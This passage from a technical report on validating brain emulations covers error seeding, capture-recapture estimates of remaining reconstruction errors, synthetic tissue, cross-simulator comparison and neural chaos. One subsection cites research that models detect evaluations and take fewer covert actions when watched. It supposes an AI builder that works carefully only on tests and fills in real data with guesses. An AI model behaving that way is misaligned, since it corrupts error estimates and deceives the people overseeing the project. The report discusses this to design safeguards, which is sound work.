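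Antibodies against receptors could help settle such cases. Tavakoli and colleagues located one kind of glutamate receptor at individual mouse synapses, so the approach works in principle, but each kind of receptor would need a different antibody.

A builder's labelling of synapses as excitatory or inhibitory may be easier to check by eye in human tissue than in fly tissue, at least for the common transmitters. In vertebrates, people can often tell the two types apart in electron microscope images by the shape of the vesicles, the small packets that hold transmitter, or by the symmetry of the synapse.

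### The same brain or another one

The strongest checks use the same specimen, since another brain can only suggest what is typical. *Rosetta Brains* (2014) suggests that combining many kinds of measurement on one piece of tissue could help correct errors. For example, researchers could use RNA levels to check a cell type they had inferred from synaptic proteins and wiring.

Genetic engineering allows especially direct checks in animals. *Genetically targeted 3D visualisation of Drosophila neurons under Electron Microscopy* (Ng, Browning and colleagues, 2016) describes giving chosen fly neurons a marker that both X-ray and electron microscopes can detect. If a builder's reconstruction of a marked neuron ran into unmarked tissue, it would probably contain a merge error. A human emulation project could test its builders on animals marked this way.

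The last column of the table is inference.

| Method | Specimen used in the reported checks | What it could check in one human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Light microscopy of single neurons | Other flies | Whether a neuron's shape is typical, using other people's tissue |
| LICONN | The same tissue for tracing, other animals for comparison with electron microscopy | Molecules and local wiring in pieces set aside from the scan |
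| X-rays | The same tissue, before electron microscopy | Gaps, cracks and large branches in every block |
| Protein barcodes | The same tissue | Joins between fragments, if a virus had delivered the tags during life |
| Transmitter prediction | Labels from other flies | Likely transmitters, with antibody tests on pieces set aside |

Barcoding is the least practical method to use in a person. A virus would have to carry foreign genes into neurons throughout the living brain, so barcoding would not work on a brain that is already preserved.

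Evidence from other brains is probably more reliable for molecules than for wiring. Eckstein and colleagues expect a cell type to use the same transmitters in different individuals, because individuals share patterns of gene activity. If the same is true of people, antibody tests on donated tissue could show which transmitter a type of human neuron releases, but not whether a builder had assigned a neuron to the right type.

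Tissue set aside from the same brain could help check a reconstruction. Each piece would have to be prepared either for electron microscopy, with heavy-metal staining, or for LICONN, which expands the tissue. But many axons would cross from an electron microscopy block into a neighbouring LICONN piece. If builders could follow an axon across the boundary, antibodies in the LICONN piece would identify its transmitter, which would usually be the same in the electron microscopy block. Errors in matching axons at the boundary would limit the test, and it couldn't check neurons that never reached a set-aside piece.

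## Planting errors and estimating those nobody found

Comparing builders, settling their disputes and testing tissue by other methods all find errors, but a project also needs to know roughly how many are left. Software engineers have had two ways to estimate this since the 1970s. They can plant known errors and count how many the checkers find, or give two checkers the same material and count how many errors both find.

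### Error seeding and mutation testing

Harlan Mills of IBM suggested planting errors, a method called error seeding, according to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force. Somebody inserts known errors into a program, and a debugger who doesn't know what they are looks for errors as usual. The share of planted errors that the debugger finds is then an estimate of the share of real errors found:

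real errors in total = real errors found × (errors planted ÷ planted errors found)

Suppose a project plants 200 errors, and its checkers find 180 of them along with 900 real ones. They found 90% of the planted errors, so they probably found about 90% of the real ones too, which would mean about 1,000 real errors existed and 100 remain. Even if the planted errors were exactly like the real ones, chance alone could plausibly put the number remaining anywhere from about 50 to 160.

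Estimating how many errors nobody found is useful because a raw count of the errors found is hard to interpret. *Software Quality*, an article for programmers, notes that if testers find many faults early, many others probably remain.

Mutation testing measures how thorough a set of tests is by planting errors. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and finds what share of the copies fail at least one test. A project could do the same with a brain emulation by making one neuron in each copy inhibit its targets instead of exciting them, then running its usual tests of behaviour. If most such changes went unnoticed, passing the tests would be weak evidence that the wiring was right. Some changes have no effect on how a program behaves, and the same may be true of an emulation, so the share caught would rarely reach 100%.

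### Capture-recapture with two checkers

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The Air Force report credits M. Hyman with applying this method to software. Two debuggers work without contact, and the errors on the first debugger's list serve as the marked fish.

Suppose checker A finds 900 errors, checker B finds 800, and 760 are on both lists. B found 760 of A's 900, or 84%. If B is equally good at finding the errors that A missed, then B's 800 are 84% of all the errors:

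total = 900 × 800 ÷ 760 ≈ 947

The two lists contain 940 different errors between them, so only about seven remain.

If there are also 200 errors that neither checker can detect, perhaps because the images mislead both of them, A still finds 900, B still finds 800, and 760 still match. The estimate stays at 947, but the true total is now about 1,147, and neither checker has found about 207 of those errors. The calculation can't reveal the undetectable errors, and its standard error of about three makes the wrong estimate look very precise.

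Errors that are merely hard to find have a weaker version of the same effect, since they tend to be hard for both checkers. If N is the true number of errors, p_A and p_B are the shares that each checker finds, and Cov is the covariance between their chances of finding an error, then on average:

estimate ≈ N × p_A p_B ÷ (p_A p_B + Cov)

The Air Force report gives an invented example of a program with 1,200 easy errors, 600 of medium difficulty and 200 hard ones. One debugger finds 500 errors, the other finds 580, and 170 are common to both, which gives an estimate of 1,706 instead of the true 2,000. Estimating each difficulty group separately gives the right totals for the easy and medium errors. But the second debugger finds no hard errors, so there is no estimate for the group the project most needs to know about.

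The report adds that the estimate can also be too high if the debuggers use different techniques and so tend to find different errors. Using two very different checkers on a brain reconstruction might therefore overestimate the number of errors nobody found, which is safer than underestimating it.

Estimates from small samples are also very uncertain. If two debuggers each find 25 errors and four of those are the same, the estimated total is 156, but the report's 90% confidence interval runs from 88 to 328.

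For a brain reconstruction, somebody would also have to decide whether two checkers had reported the same error. Both might notice that two neurons had been merged by mistake but mark the merge in different places. If 40 of the 760 shared errors were wrongly counted as different, the estimate would rise from 947 to 1,000.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that researchers introduced capture-recapture in 1992 to software inspections, in which people read code or documents to find faults. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) noted that few studies had compared the method's predictions with the number of defects that actually remained.

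### Planting errors in a brain reconstruction

Planted errors are attractive in connectomics because trustworthy reference reconstructions are scarce. Plaza and Funke note that one reference volume of fly tissue took five years of human proofreading and was less than a thousandth the size of the fly's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully proofread only about 2% of the neurons in MICrONS, the mouse dataset.

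A project could plant errors at several stages. The last column of the table is partly inference.

| What the project plants | Whose work it tests | Why the test may be too easy |
|---|---|---|
| False splits and merges in a copy of a finished segmentation | Proofreaders and adjudicators | Software may cut or join neurons where the membranes are clear |
| Deleted, blurred or mirrored sections in a copy of the images | Builders | Real damage also tears and shifts the tissue nearby |
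| False synapses, or synapses with the wrong direction or sign | Synapse checkers and tests of the running emulation | Random spots look less like synapses than a detector's real mistakes do |
| Synthetic tissue | The whole process | It contains only what its designers put in |

Researchers have trained automated proofreaders on artificial merges. In *Morphological Error Detection in 3D Segmentations* (2017), Rolnick, Meirovitch and colleagues joined neighbouring objects in two automatic segmentations of mouse cortex and recorded where the objects touched. Their network, MergeNet, learned to recognise these places from the objects' three-dimensional shapes, without using the microscope images.

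When MergeNet was trained only on the segmentation it was tested on, its accuracy on artificial merges it had not seen was 90.0% for the better segmentation and 77.3% for the poorer one. Training on both segmentations raised its accuracy to 91.9% and 84.5%.

MergeNet also found real merges in a block of rat cortex, but Rolnick and colleagues could not measure its accuracy on them well because people have marked enough real merges in only a few volumes. It also wrongly flagged a glial cell as a merge, since its training data contained no glia. The 90% was measured on planted errors, and MergeNet's success rate on real ones could be quite different.

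MergeNet was still useful for comparing segmentations without ground truth. It flagged 33 of the 300 largest objects in a block when a simple program did the segmentation, and 15 when a more advanced version did. Two builders' reconstructions could be ranked the same way, but the ranking would be unfair if one builder's errors resembled the artificial merges more closely than the other's did.

In *Guided Proofreading of Automatic Segmentations for Connectomics* (2017), Haehn, Kaynig and colleagues used real split errors instead. They compared an automatic segmentation of mouse cortex with an expert's and collected 112,760 image patches of false boundaries and the same number of correct ones. Their network classified about 97% of validation patches correctly. To find merge errors, they had software draw 50 possible boundaries through each segment and used the same network to check whether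 any looked like a real boundary.

Huang and colleagues trained Autoproof on proofreaders' real decisions, and they warn that a specially constructed benchmark may not have the same mix of errors as real proofreading. Their test set kept the natural proportions, with only 20% of the proposed joins correct. A checker can do well on a test that is half errors and still raise far too many false alarms when errors are rare. Rolnick and colleagues trained MergeNet on equal numbers of merges and ordinary places, and had to count a place as a merge only if its score exceeded 0.9.

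The synapse test by Li and colleagues shows that convincing false examples are hard to make. For each real fly synapse, they chose a random point at least 600 nanometres from any marked synapse and asked models whether it was a synapse. Their best adapted language model scored 85.5% on fly tissue and 93.5% on mouse tissue. But a detector's false synapses usually look like synapses, which is why the detector marked them. A checker that reliably rejects random points might still accept many false detections from FlyWire's synapse detector.

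A project could plant damage fairly easily by deleting good sections from a copy of the scan. It could then ask a builder to trace neurons across the gaps and compare the result with tracings made from the complete images. If the builder made about 3,000 crossings without a mistake, the project could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one crossing in a thousand. One section through dense tissue could supply that many crossings, but they would share local conditions, so the project should spread them over many sections.

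A project could also mirror a copy of the images and see whether anybody notices. Given how long FAFB's reversed images went unexplained, this would be a sensible test of the procedures for checking a scan.

### Synthetic tissue

Synthetic tissue could test a builder from start to finish, because its designers choose every connection in advance. So far, researchers have made several of the parts separately.

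In *MoGen*, Rieger et al. (2026) describe a network that generates realistic neuron shapes. They added millions of these shapes to the training data of a program that judges whether a reconstructed piece looks like a plausible neuron. This reduced the remaining split and merge errors by 4.4%, which they estimate would save over 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. The shapes come without microscope images or synaptic wiring, so they would not be enough on their own to test a builder.

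*Contextual Cellular Growth (ConCeG) of neural cells for realistic grey matter tissue* (2026) fills a space with whole cells. It measures real neurons from public collections, places cell bodies at the densities found in each layer of cortex, and grows branches towards target points. The tissue is meant for simulating diffusion MRI, a scan that detects how water moves through tissue. Testing a brain builder with it would also require adding synapses and simulating electron microscope images, including faults such as dark neurons and torn sections.

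The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works on brain emulation, has the most ambitious plan. Its Brain Emulation Challenge generates synthetic brains with known ground truth and produces datasets from them, according to its December newsletter (Carboncopies, 2025). Researchers will apply their own methods to the data and learn where those methods succeed or fail. The challenge had not launched by then, and the newsletter gives no scores for any method.

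Carboncopies wants to test working models as well as wiring maps. A synthetic brain would help because its designers would know the exact strength of every synapse, which nobody knows for any real brain.

The main weakness of synthetic tissue is that its designers can only include what they know about. If they left out gap junctions, a builder that never looked for them could get a perfect score. Designers and builders who learned from the same textbooks and datasets might make the same simplifications, so the designers should be independent of the builders.

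### Conditions for a valid test

Planted errors have to resemble real ones in kind and difficulty. Suppose that in the first example the checkers find 90% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones. The 900 real errors they found would then be out of a total of 1,500, leaving 600 unfound, six times the estimate. Calculating a separate detection rate for each kind of error would help, as it does with capture-recapture. If the checkers found none of the planted errors of some kind, the project could not estimate how many real errors of that kind remained, but it would know that its checkers could not detect them.

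Proofreaders' past corrections are a good source of realistic errors. Li and colleagues mention that FlyWire took about three million proofreading edits, and their tests of split and merge errors came from edit histories like these. But those errors were all easy enough for somebody to notice, so putting them back into a segmentation would overestimate how well checkers find the ones nobody has noticed.

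The checkers also must not know which errors are planted. Haehn and colleagues took a similar precaution with people. Their software showed two versions of a boundary without revealing which was current and which was the proposed correction. AI checkers need stricter precautions because they may have seen the answers in published edit histories during training.

Small details of a test can also reveal the answers. Li and colleagues left out one of the available views when testing for merge errors, because its angle had been calculated from the corrected segmentation. They also placed real and false synapses at the same distance from the centre of the picture, so that a model could not learn to tell them apart by position. A project that planted errors with editing software should also run the software on some places without planted errors, in case the software leaves traces.

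Finally, somebody has to remove every planted error. *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997) describes forgetting to do so as a common problem and warns that removing them can introduce new errors. It recommends planting only errors that add one or two lines, which programmers can delete safely.

A brain project could avoid much of this risk by planting errors only in a copy of the reconstruction and then transferring the corrections of real errors to the original. Some corrections would need another look, because a checker might have cut a neuron in the wrong place while trying to undo a planted merge nearby. The project should also keep the copy out of later training data.

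### When AI systems recognise a test

Evidence is growing that AI models can tell when somebody is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the human baseline was 0.92.

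Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware that they are being evaluated. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 says that models now distinguish tests from real-world use more often than before.

These findings come mostly from language models working with text. It is unknown whether a builder could recognise a planted merge in a block of tissue. Synthetic tissue might be easier to spot, since artificial images probably all differ from real ones in some consistent way.

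If a checker could recognize planted errors, the project would underestimate how many real errors remained, even if the checker did not mean to mislead anybody. Suppose a checker learns that planted errors have unusually smooth edges and finds 198 of the 200 planted errors, but only 900 of the 1,000 real ones. The project would estimate that there were 909 real errors and that nine remained, when 100 actually remained.

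A builder that behaved differently during tests would be a more serious problem. It might trace synthetic tissue carefully from the images but, to save effort, fill in unclear parts of a real brain with what is typical. Its score would then be accurate for the synthetic tissue but not for the real brain.

A project could check whether its planted errors resemble real ones by asking a separate AI system to tell them apart from real errors that people had found in the same material. If the system did much better than guessing, the checkers might be able to as well. A failure would be less informative, because a more capable checker might notice something the system missed. Planting a few errors in every batch of real work would also help, because checkers could not then recognize a test by when it was given.

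Capture-recapture avoids this problem because it uses no planted errors that checkers could recognise. But two checkers built on the same base model would probably miss the same errors, which would make the estimate too low. Using both methods is therefore worthwhile, and if they gave very different totals for one kind of error, at least one of them would be unreliable.

A further test uses real errors found later by a method the checkers didn't have, such as antibody labelling or re-imaging a section. If the checkers had found 90% of the planted errors but only 70% of these real ones, the planted errors were probably too easy or too recognisable, and the project should base its estimate on the 70%. That figure could also be too high, because it covers only errors the later method could reveal.

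## Running one brain model on different simulators and hardware

Even if the wiring map is correct, the simulator (the program that computes the brain's activity from it) can have faults. A project can look for them by running the same model on different simulators or chips and comparing the results. This doesn't require a second brain, scan or reconstruction. But two correct versions rarely give exactly the same numbers, so the people comparing them need to know how much difference to expect.

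### Why the same equations give different numbers

One cause of differing results is the order in which a computer adds a neuron's inputs. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a neuron receives inputs of 1,000, 4 and −1,000. Adding them in that order gives 0, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000. Adding the 4 last gives 4. Real computers usually keep 7 or 16 digits, so their errors are much smaller, but the order can still change the sum. When many processors work in parallel, inputs may arrive in a different order on each run.

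Limits on the size of numbers can also make results depend on the order of operations. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) simulated the male fly's nervous system on one FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. The chip replaces any value above a maximum with that maximum. If the maximum were 100 and a value stood at 90, adding 20 and then subtracting 20 would give 80, but subtracting first would give 90. Ye's chip therefore always delivers spikes in order of neuron number. With the order fixed, two ways of storing spikes in transit gave bit-for-bit identical results on six test inputs.

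Most simulators advance in fixed time steps, often 0.1 or 1 millisecond, and allow spikes only at the boundaries between steps. NEST, a widely used simulator, normally moves each spike to the next boundary, so its neurons fire slightly late. Simulators also differ in how they solve the equations within a step. For simple neurons, NEST uses the exact solution. SpiNNaker, a computer developed at the University of Manchester with many small processors, treats the input current as constant during each step.

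SpiNNaker also stores numbers with a fixed number of binary places. Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, show that this changes the constant 0.04 in a common neuron model to 0.03998. In their example, a voltage that should fall at a rate of 10 falls at 10.12, and the neuron fires late.

Finally, different simulators may use different random number generators, so the neurons receive different random inputs. In a network with chaotic activity, tiny differences of any of these kinds grow quickly. Researchers can therefore often compare simulators only by the statistics of the simulated activity, according to *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations*.

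### A patch of cortex on two simulators

The best-known comparison is *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018). It used Potjans and Diesmann's model of the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, which has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. NEST and SpiNNaker each simulated ten seconds of activity from the same model description, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The reference was a version of NEST that lets spikes occur between time steps.

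For each of the model's eight groups of neurons, the team compared how often neurons fired, how irregular the gaps between their spikes were, and how strongly pairs of neurons tended to fire together. All three measures matched closely. The team also reran the reference simulation with different random seeds, the starting values of a random number generator. Changing the seed altered the results about as much as switching simulators did, so SpiNNaker's lower precision made little difference to this model, even though it stored a typical synaptic weight 1 to 2% too small.

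To achieve this match, SpiNNaker had to run 20 times slower than real time so that its processors could finish each step before the next began. It also lost some spikes until the team staggered the times at which processors sent them. *Towards a Bio-Inspired Real-Time Neuromorphic Cerebellum* reports tests of cells from a cerebellum model in which firing rates on the two simulators differed by at most 1.2 spikes per second, but SpiNNaker's arithmetic made the voltages drift apart.

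Matching statistics like these would be too weak a test for a brain emulation. Each run of the cortex model drew new connections at random, according to set probabilities. A simulator that scrambled the connections within each group would have passed, because the result would have been another valid draw. In an emulation of one person's brain the particular connections matter, so a checker has to compare each neuron with its counterpart in the other version.

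### Disagreements that exposed faults

Trensch and colleagues, together with Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, found faults by looking for disagreement between two versions of the same model. They took a published model of 1,000 neurons, written in C by Eugene Izhikevich, and built a SpiNNaker version of it. They ran the C program for five simulated hours while its synapses learned, and saved the connection strengths after each hour. With learning switched off, they then ran both versions for a minute from each saved state, using the same wiring, delays and input. Any difference between the versions therefore had to come from the code or the arithmetic.

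The table gives the difference between the two versions' averages, divided by the spread among neurons or pairs of neurons. The first row covers only the state saved after five hours, and the other rows are averages over all five states.

| Stage of the work | Firing rate | Regularity of spikes | Correlation between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SpiNNaker version | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| After better arithmetic in both versions | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.07 |
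| After a repair to SpiNNaker's threshold check | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

In the early version, a few neurons had strange correlations with many others. Eight neurons turned out to be firing 1,000 times per second for several hundred milliseconds at a time. Their voltage calculation had exceeded the largest number SpiNNaker's format could hold, so the value wrapped round to a negative number.

Better arithmetic made the firing rates and correlations agree, but SpiNNaker's neurons now fired too regularly. The team traced this to a fault that slightly delayed spikes, in the code that detects when a neuron reaches its threshold. If they had compared only rates and correlations, they would have accepted the faulty program. Repairing the fault made the firing rates agree less well, so the delay had probably been cancelling part of another error. Trensch and colleagues suspect that this other error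 comes from rounding the synaptic weights.

The final versions were still far from identical neuron by neuron. Gutzen and colleagues compared which neurons' firing rates rose and fell together in each version, on a scale where 1 means identical. The versions scored about 0.18 to 0.21, versus 0.08 to 0.11 when the neurons' labels were shuffled. Some of the difference between versions may be noise, since each run lasted only a minute.

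The comparison also exposed problems in the original program. Its time steps were so coarse that voltages could reach 1,700 before the program detected that they had passed the threshold of 30. Izhikevich's paper had reported groups of neurons that fire in repeating, precisely timed patterns. The C program produced about 34% fewer of these groups with more accurate arithmetic.

Both versions ended up using the same method to solve the equations, which made them less independent. Both also still delivered spikes in one-millisecond steps, and Trensch and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the versions could not reveal errors caused by this shared step.

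### The fly brain model and its copies

The brain model by Shiu and colleagues (2024), which Eon Systems used for its virtual fly, has become a common test case because its equations are simple. Each neuron has a voltage v and an input g:

dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g) / τ_m,  dg/dt = −g / τ_g

Here v₀ is the resting voltage, τ_m is 20 milliseconds and τ_g is 5. Each arriving spike adds 0.275 millivolts to g for every synapse in the connection, or subtracts it if the connection is inhibitory. A neuron fires when v rises 7 millivolts above rest, then resets and stays inactive for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach other neurons. About 160 synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

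According to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Shiu and colleagues took every constant except synapse strength from earlier fly models and recordings. They chose that strength so that stimulating sugar-sensing neurons would activate a motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. Changing it by 30% made little difference to their results.

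In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) moved the model from the Brian 2 simulator to another, STACS, and then to 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are designed for networks of spiking neurons. They kept the wiring, equations and constants the same. In each version they stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons with random spikes, averaged ten runs, and compared each neuron's firing rate with that of the same neuron in Brian 2.

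STACS matched Brian 2 closely. On Loihi 2, some neurons fired slightly too fast and a cluster of very active ones fired too slowly. The team suspected two causes. Their Loihi 2 version could store connection weights only between −256 and 255, so they had capped 1,091 of the model's weights, which ranged from −2,405 to 1,897. They had also simplified how the artificial input reached the sugar-sensing neurons.

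To test these explanations, the team made the same changes in STACS. Capping the weights reproduced the neurons that fired too fast, and simplifying the input reproduced the ones that fired too slowly. With both changes, STACS matched the chips. A project could settle other disagreements between simulators by copying a suspected cause from one version into the other and checking whether the disagreement disappears.

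The capped weights were only 0.007% of the total, but they included the strongest connections, and capping them visibly changed firing rates. This test could easily miss other errors, because only about 0.3% of the fly's neurons fired, and a mistake in the outgoing connections of the silent neurons would not have affected the results.

Ye's FPGA model uses the male fly's wiring with the same time constants, threshold and delays. Ye compressed each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24 to fit the model on one chip. To test the compressed model, Ye showed the virtual fly 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits and used a separately trained program to read each digit from the fly's neural activity. The compressed model gave the same answer as the uncompressed one for every picture. In longer runs, its average error in firing rate was at most 0.23 spikes per second, but only 42% of spikes matched exactly.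 Ye attributes the mismatch to rounding and cut-off values, citing a 2007 review of spiking simulators by Brette and colleagues.

Ye also tried a cruder 24-bit format, tuned to recognise digits accurately. It lost 63% of the spikes and its activity bore little resemblance to the original's, but it identified slightly more digits correctly, 87.8% compared with 86.9%. Testing digit recognition alone would therefore have favoured the version with the worse internal dynamics.

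### Shared formats, exact reruns and independent rewriting

Several tools and formats let researchers describe a model once and run it on different simulators or hardware. PyNN, which van Albada and colleagues used, is a programming interface for several simulators. NeuroML is a standard file format for neurons, synapses and networks, and SONATA is one for storing large networks and their activity. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes using a NeuroML converter to move a model of the nematode worm's nervous system to Intel's Loihi 2 chip.

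A shared format prevents copying mistakes, but any wrong number in the shared description ends up in every version. Simulators may also interpret the description differently. Gutzen and colleagues caution that how well PyNN works depends on how closely each simulator follows it. Trensch and colleagues, for example, could not inject a current into neurons on SpiNNaker as the model required, so they imitated it with artificial spikes.

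If somebody reruns the original code with the same random seed, software and order of operations, the output should match the original to the last bit. Trensch and colleagues used this while tidying the C program, checking after every change that the output was still identical. An outside party could use it to confirm that a published emulation result came from the published code. However, a rerun reproduces every bug, so a match is no evidence that the code is right.

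Rewriting a simulator from the written description alone is a better way to find bugs, and it also shows whether the description is complete. For example, the equations above do not specify what happens to a spike that arrives while a neuron is inactive. Ye's version ignores the spike, but another programmer might reasonably add it to g.

None of these comparisons was an independent rewrite from the model's specification alone. Wang and colleagues worked from the Brian 2 model, Trensch and colleagues studied the C program before writing their own version, and van Albada and colleagues used one PyNN description. An emulation project could give a second team only the equations, constants and wiring map, without the first team's code. AI systems could write such simulators cheaply, though their programs would probably share some mistakes.

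The second team should begin with small tests, because differences are easier to trace before they spread through a network. Trensch and colleagues compared single neurons with a highly accurate solver and checked their SpiNNaker setup on a network of 20 neurons. The team can also shorten the time step in both versions. If the disagreement shrinks, the step size probably caused it. If it stays the same, a programming fault or a difference of interpretation is more likely.

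### Errors that every simulator repeats

These checks all find faults in code and arithmetic, but they don't test whether the model's equations or wiring match the brain.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* ran Shiu and colleagues' equations, without retuning, on Bates and colleagues' map of a female fly. In that map each Kenyon cell averages 36.6 outgoing synaptic links, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly, and the simulation did not correct for the difference. If the map missed most of these links, every accurate simulator would give the Kenyon cells the same weak output.

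Agreement between simulators and hardware doesn't test the model's equations either. Shiu and colleagues treat glutamate as inhibitory everywhere, which is probably wrong for some neurons, and leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details an emulation needs. Brian 2, STACS and Loihi 2 would produce matching responses to sugar whichever details turn out to be needed.

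Testing a brain model on several simulators makes errors in the model itself easier to find. If two independently written simulators agree with each other but not with recordings from the living brain, the cause is probably in the model's wiring, constants or equations, so the project can check those first.

Disagreement between well-written simulators can also point to a problem in the model itself. In Izhikevich's model, the number of neuron groups that fired in precisely timed patterns depended heavily on how the program solved the equations. A real brain has no time step, so if shortening the simulation's time step made an emulated memory or habit disappear, that memory or habit would probably be an artifact of the calculation.

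## Comparing two running emulations of one brain

Two good emulations built separately from the same scan would probably stop matching within seconds if we compared when every neuron fires, even if both started in the same state and received the same input, because many networks of neurons are chaotic.

### How fast two copies drift apart

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its state grow exponentially. Suppose two copies of an emulation start a small distance δ apart, perhaps because they round numbers differently. After a time t, the distance between them is roughly:

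δ(t) ≈ δ × e^(λt)

The average growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. The copies separate if λ is positive, in which case the system is chaotic, and converge if it is negative. A network has many exponents, one for each independent way its state can change, and the largest soon determines how fast the copies separate or converge.

If the people comparing the copies can tolerate a distance of up to Δ, the copies stay close enough for about:

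t ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose λ is 10 per second, so that differences grow by a factor of about 2.7 every tenth of a second. If the copies start 10⁻¹² of a neuron's normal voltage range apart, and the tolerance is 0.1 of that range, they stay together for about 2.5 seconds. Starting them a thousand times closer adds only 0.7 seconds. To stay together for a minute, the copies would have to match to about 260 decimal places at the start, and to stay together for an hour, they would have to match to more than 15,000.

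Emulations from different builders would be much further apart than two copies of one program, because their wiring maps and parameters differ. If their states differed by 1% at the start, the formula gives less than a quarter of a second.

### Evidence that cortex amplifies small differences

Neurons in the cortex fire irregularly in a living animal, although an isolated neuron responds reliably to repeated presentations of the same varying input. The usual explanation is that each neuron receives strong excitation and strong inhibition that nearly cancel, so it fires only when a fluctuation pushes the total over its threshold. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky (1996), in *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity*, showed that large, sparsely connected networks settle into this balanced state on their own. *A theory for self-sustained balanced states* (2025)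 explains that the mechanism needs no fine tuning, which makes it plausible for real brains.

The balanced state in their model was strongly chaotic. Its neurons were either on or off, and nearby states separated faster than exponentially, which makes the largest Lyapunov exponent infinite. Starting the copies closer together would hardly delay their separation in such a network.

London, Roth and colleagues (2010) looked for this kind of amplification in anaesthetised rats in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*. They injected small pulses of current into neurons in the part of the cortex that handles whisker touch, and measured how much each pulse changed the chance of a spike. From this they estimated that one synaptic input raises the receiving neuron's chance of a spike by about 0.019. Each neuron contacts about 1,500 others, so one extra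 spike causes about 28 more, give or take 13. Unchecked, this growth would produce about 17 million extra spikes after five rounds. In practice, extra excitation and extra inhibition increasingly cancel each other out.

In a second experiment, London and colleagues triggered single spikes in one neuron and recorded its neighbours. The neighbours' firing rates rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second, close to the predicted 0.04 to 0.08. The rats were anaesthetised, which could affect some results, though the team expected little effect on the estimate of 28.

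Models allow a cleaner test because researchers can run them twice. Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, simulated the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to it. They changed one spike among millions in a version without noise, and the network's firing completely reorganised within half a second.

In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) saved the complete state of a detailed model of 31,346 neurons in rat cortex, then resumed it twice with different random numbers. These numbers determine, for example, whether a spike releases any transmitter at a given synapse. Within 20 milliseconds, the typical voltage difference between the two runs was more than half that between unrelated runs. They then fixed the random numbers and added a single spike to one neuron. The runs separated more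 slowly but eventually became about as different as before.

### How chaotic real brains are

Irregular firing does not prove that a network is chaotic. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) calculated the Lyapunov exponents for networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in the balanced state. At every firing rate and connection strength tested, all the exponents were negative except the one that is always zero. Tiny differences between two copies therefore died away, even though the neurons fired irregularly.

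The result depends on how the model neuron produces a spike. A real neuron's voltage accelerates as it approaches a spike, while a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron fires at a threshold. Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, found chaos with finite positive exponents in similar networks of theta neurons, which include the acceleration. Neurons were most sensitive to disturbance when their voltage was close to where the acceleration begins. *Dynamics and computation in mixed networks containing neurons that accelerate towards spiking* (2018) describes the same contrast between the two kinds of neuron. Even so, Harish and Hansel (2015), in *Asynchronous Rate Chaos in Spiking Neuronal Circuits*, considered it unclear whether chaos is a general property of neural circuits or requires particular cells or wiring.

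The stability results are relevant to current emulations because the fly brain model by Shiu and colleagues uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. However, the results come from much simpler networks and may not carry over to the fly's wiring. If they do, the activity of two such emulations could keep matching for longer than that of two copies of the real brain would.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the variability in living cortex is noise. London and colleagues estimated that amplified disturbances make a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and argued that the cortex therefore probably carries information in average firing rates, not in the exact timing of spikes. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice touching things with their whiskers. More than 70% of spikes came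 in millisecond-scale periods after a touch, and the responses often varied as little as theoretically possible.

The two findings are compatible if strong input temporarily overrides the chaos. London and colleagues limited their conclusion to slowly changing stimuli and higher-order computation. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012) reports that single neurons in a chaotic model can still fire very precisely at times. In Nolte and colleagues' model, some neurons fired at almost the same times in every run while the network received realistic touch signals. However, two runs resumed from the same state still lost their extra similarity as quickly as they did without input.

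Two correct emulations might agree closely just after a sudden noise, then differ in almost every spike while the emulated person sits quietly thinking. Moment-by-moment matching over long runs is the wrong test, because even an exact copy of the living brain would fail it.

### Comparisons that allow for chaos

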